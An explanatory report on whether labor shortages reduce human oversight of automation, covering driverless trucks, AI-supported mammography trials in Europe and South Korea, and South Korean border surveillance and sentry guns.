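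The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, sued California on August 5. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's claim that the new rules could eventually eliminate about 400,000 jobs. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), a commentary from the free-market R Street Institute, calls the union's new course obstructionist. As with the American dockworkers, people who want to save jobs are among the strongest supporters of keeping a human operator.

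In October 2026, the US transportation department set out how automated vehicles, including trucks, could go beyond limited deployments (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*). The United States has a younger population than Japan and a disputed labor shortage, yet it has let some trucks operate with fewer legal duties of supervision than Japan imposes on a slow bus. This is evidence against the idea that scarcity determines how much oversight the law requires.

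### A second pair of eyes in breast screening

European breast screening programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. Many programs are short of radiologists, and fewer than one mammogram in a hundred shows cancer, so the second reading is an obvious place to save labor.

Swedish researchers tested this in a randomized trial before recommending it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

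*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports all the results except the reading workload, which comes from a 2023 interim analysis.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
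| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. They matter most for safety, because a radiologist may have missed some of them. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed.

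The 80.5% may also partly reflect the detection of slow-growing cancers that would have appeared later or never caused harm. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the 262 found in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

The cut in workload follows almost directly from the formula. About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% fewer. The software chose which women got a second reader without a person approving the choice, though it didn't decide alone whether anyone had cancer.

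Jessie Gommers, the article's first author, said the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still reads every image (ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026). The radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced and used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. A clinic that relies on inexperienced radiologists because it is short of staff might get worse results.

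#### How much labor does it save?

In Norway, AI could save a modest amount of radiologist time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) counted 247,122 screening examinations in 2024 and allowed one minute for each of the two readings. That is 8,237 hours, or 6.5 years of work at seven hours a day and 180 days a year. If AI replaced one of the two readers for every examination, the country would save about 3.3 years of work.

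But radiologists at the breast centers spend only 9% of their time reading mammograms, so the saving is about 4.5% of their workload. An increase in recalls could also cancel it out. Norway recalls 3.2% of screened women for further tests, which take a radiologist about an hour each. If AI raised that share to 5.5%, the additional tests would take 4.6 years of work, more than the AI had saved. Current trials suggest little or no increase in recalls, but the calculation shows that removing a human check doesn't always free much labor.

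#### Have the programs changed their rules?

Practice has changed in a few places, but two readers per mammogram remain the norm in Europe. The European Commission's breast cancer initiative conditionally recommends double rather than single reading in its guidelines. Germany requires two independent radiologists despite a shortage of them, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

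In November 2021, almost two years before the Swedish trial published its first safety results, Denmark's capital region began having only one radiologist read the mammograms that AI rated as probably normal. The review of over-detection reports that the reading workload there fell by 33.5% and that radiologists found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, up from 7.0. Those figures compare two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so something besides the use of AI may also have changed.

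In Italy, ten scientific societies have issued guidelines for breast screening under which AI would choose between single and double reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that the guidelines mention clinics short of radiologists. Il Sole 24 Ore describes them as the first such advice in Europe. The guidelines are advisory, so each screening program still has to decide whether to follow them.

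Britain wants its own evidence first, so in November 2026 researchers launched EDITH, a trial that will include nearly 700,000 women. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), one group gets standard double reading. In another, AI looks for cancers that the human readers may have missed. In the last, AI sorts images into single or double reading, as in Sweden. A person looks at every image, and women can ask the screening center not to use AI.

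Britain is short of radiologists, but it is willing to wait years for the results of a large trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening. The health service will change its process only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as current practice, according to Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that the trial won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

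In South Korea's national screening program, a single radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI can add a second opinion there, whereas in Denmark the same software could replace a second reader. In a study within the South Korean program, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.01 without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

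### Soldiers and sentries in South Korea

South Korea's armed forces shrank by about 20% between 2019 and July 2025, to 450,000 troops, according to defense ministry figures that the lawmaker Choo Mi-ae released in August 2025. That is about 50,000 fewer than the ministry says it needs, and North Korea has more than a million. The main cause of the decline was a 30% fall in the number of 20-year-old men, to about 230,000.

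Politics also contributed to the shortage. South Korea cut army service from 21 months to 18 between 2018 and 2021. If all 230,000 men a year served, the country would have 345,000 conscripts at any time with 18 months of service and about 402,000 with 21. The difference is larger than the shortfall, although many men are exempt or serve in other ways. Low birth rates don't force the government to use robots, because it could also conscript women or hire more professional soldiers.

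In Defense Innovation 4.0, a 2023 reform plan, South Korea's defense ministry cited the shrinking number of conscripts. The plan would combine soldiers with unmanned vehicles and border surveillance systems, moving from remote control to partial and eventually full autonomy. In surveillance, "full autonomy" could mean only that a camera detects an intruder without human help, which is very different from deciding to shoot.

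#### When the cameras saw and the soldiers didn't

South Korea's border with North Korea already shows how a human check can weaken without disappearing. The army has installed cameras and fence sensors along the front line so that fewer soldiers have to patrol. In February 2021, a North Korean man swam around the eastern end of the border and came ashore near Goseong. The military's investigation found that its cameras had filmed him ten times. Soldiers missed him the first eight times, even though two of those set off alarms, which the soldier on duty assumed were false.

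This is the risk in giving one supervisor ten buses. The soldiers had the duty to watch and the power to respond, but they had learned to ignore the system after frequent false alarms. A shortage would make this worse if each soldier had to watch more screens. But scarcity may not have caused the failure, because badly trained or bored soldiers can also miss an alarm in a fully staffed post.

#### Who decides to fire?

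South Korea had armed sentry robots long before its present shortage of soldiers. In the mid-2000s, a Samsung company developed the SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras that can detect people. The army tested it near the border in 2010, when the country still had well over 600,000 troops. The developers said a person had to authorize it to fire.

Another South Korean company, DoDaam, originally built its Super aEgis II gun turret to fire automatically. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that all the customers had asked for safeguards, so the company made the turret require a password from a human operator before it could fire.

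South Korea's official position is that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but not that a person must approve each shot. In 2023, it joined the United States, Japan and four other countries in proposing that states ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the others. In September 2024, it hosted a summit on military AI in Seoul, where it and about 60 other countries endorsed a nonbinding "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement, including human judgment and control over the use of force. South Korea's AI Basic Act doesn't make human control of weapons mandatory either, because it exempts systems used only for defense or national security.

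A weapon that selects its own targets might satisfy that position if an officer monitors it and can call it off. South Korea could therefore move from having a person approve each shot to having one person supervise many weapons without changing its position.

In a December 2018 Ipsos poll of 26 countries, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 74% of South Korean respondents opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, compared with 61% across all the countries. Opposition was higher only in Turkey. In India, which has no shortage of recruits, 50% supported such weapons. The poll suggests that a country can run short of soldiers without its people wanting machines to decide whom to kill, though it is old and Russia's war in Ukraine has since made drones far more familiar.

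### Which checks disappeared?

| Task | What happened to the human check | Role of scarcity | Evidence that authorities asked for first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless vehicles in Japan | A remote supervisor replaces the driver and may watch several vehicles | An official reason | Vehicle approval, a permit and local tests |
| Driverless trucks in Texas | No driver on board, and no legal duty to supervise remotely | Disputed | Mostly the company's own tests |
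| Breast screening in Denmark | One radiologist instead of two for low-risk images | One likely reason | No randomized trial |
| Breast screening in Britain | Two readers remain outside the trial | A reason for testing AI | A randomized trial of nearly 700,000 women |
| Border surveillance in South Korea | Fewer patrols, with soldiers watching cameras and alarms | A reason for further automation | No published trial |
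| Armed robots in South Korea | A person still authorizes fire in the known sentry systems | A reason to develop more unmanned weapons | No published standard for removing the person |

Labor shortages helped remove the driver from a few Japanese vehicles and probably a second radiologist from some Danish readings. In both cases a person remained, but with less to do or more to watch. On the Korean border, sensors have spread human checks more thinly without removing them. The claim that shortages weaken oversight is therefore more convincing for second checks and constant monitoring than for the last person who can stop a machine.

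The amount of evidence authorities asked for didn't depend on how scarce the workers were. Medicine already had a tradition of randomized trials, and screening programs handle enough patients to run them. Even so, the Swedish trial needed more than 100,000 women to get 175 interval cancers, and it still couldn't show whether AI had reduced the number. A town with three driverless buses will have far too few crashes to show whether one supervisor is enough.
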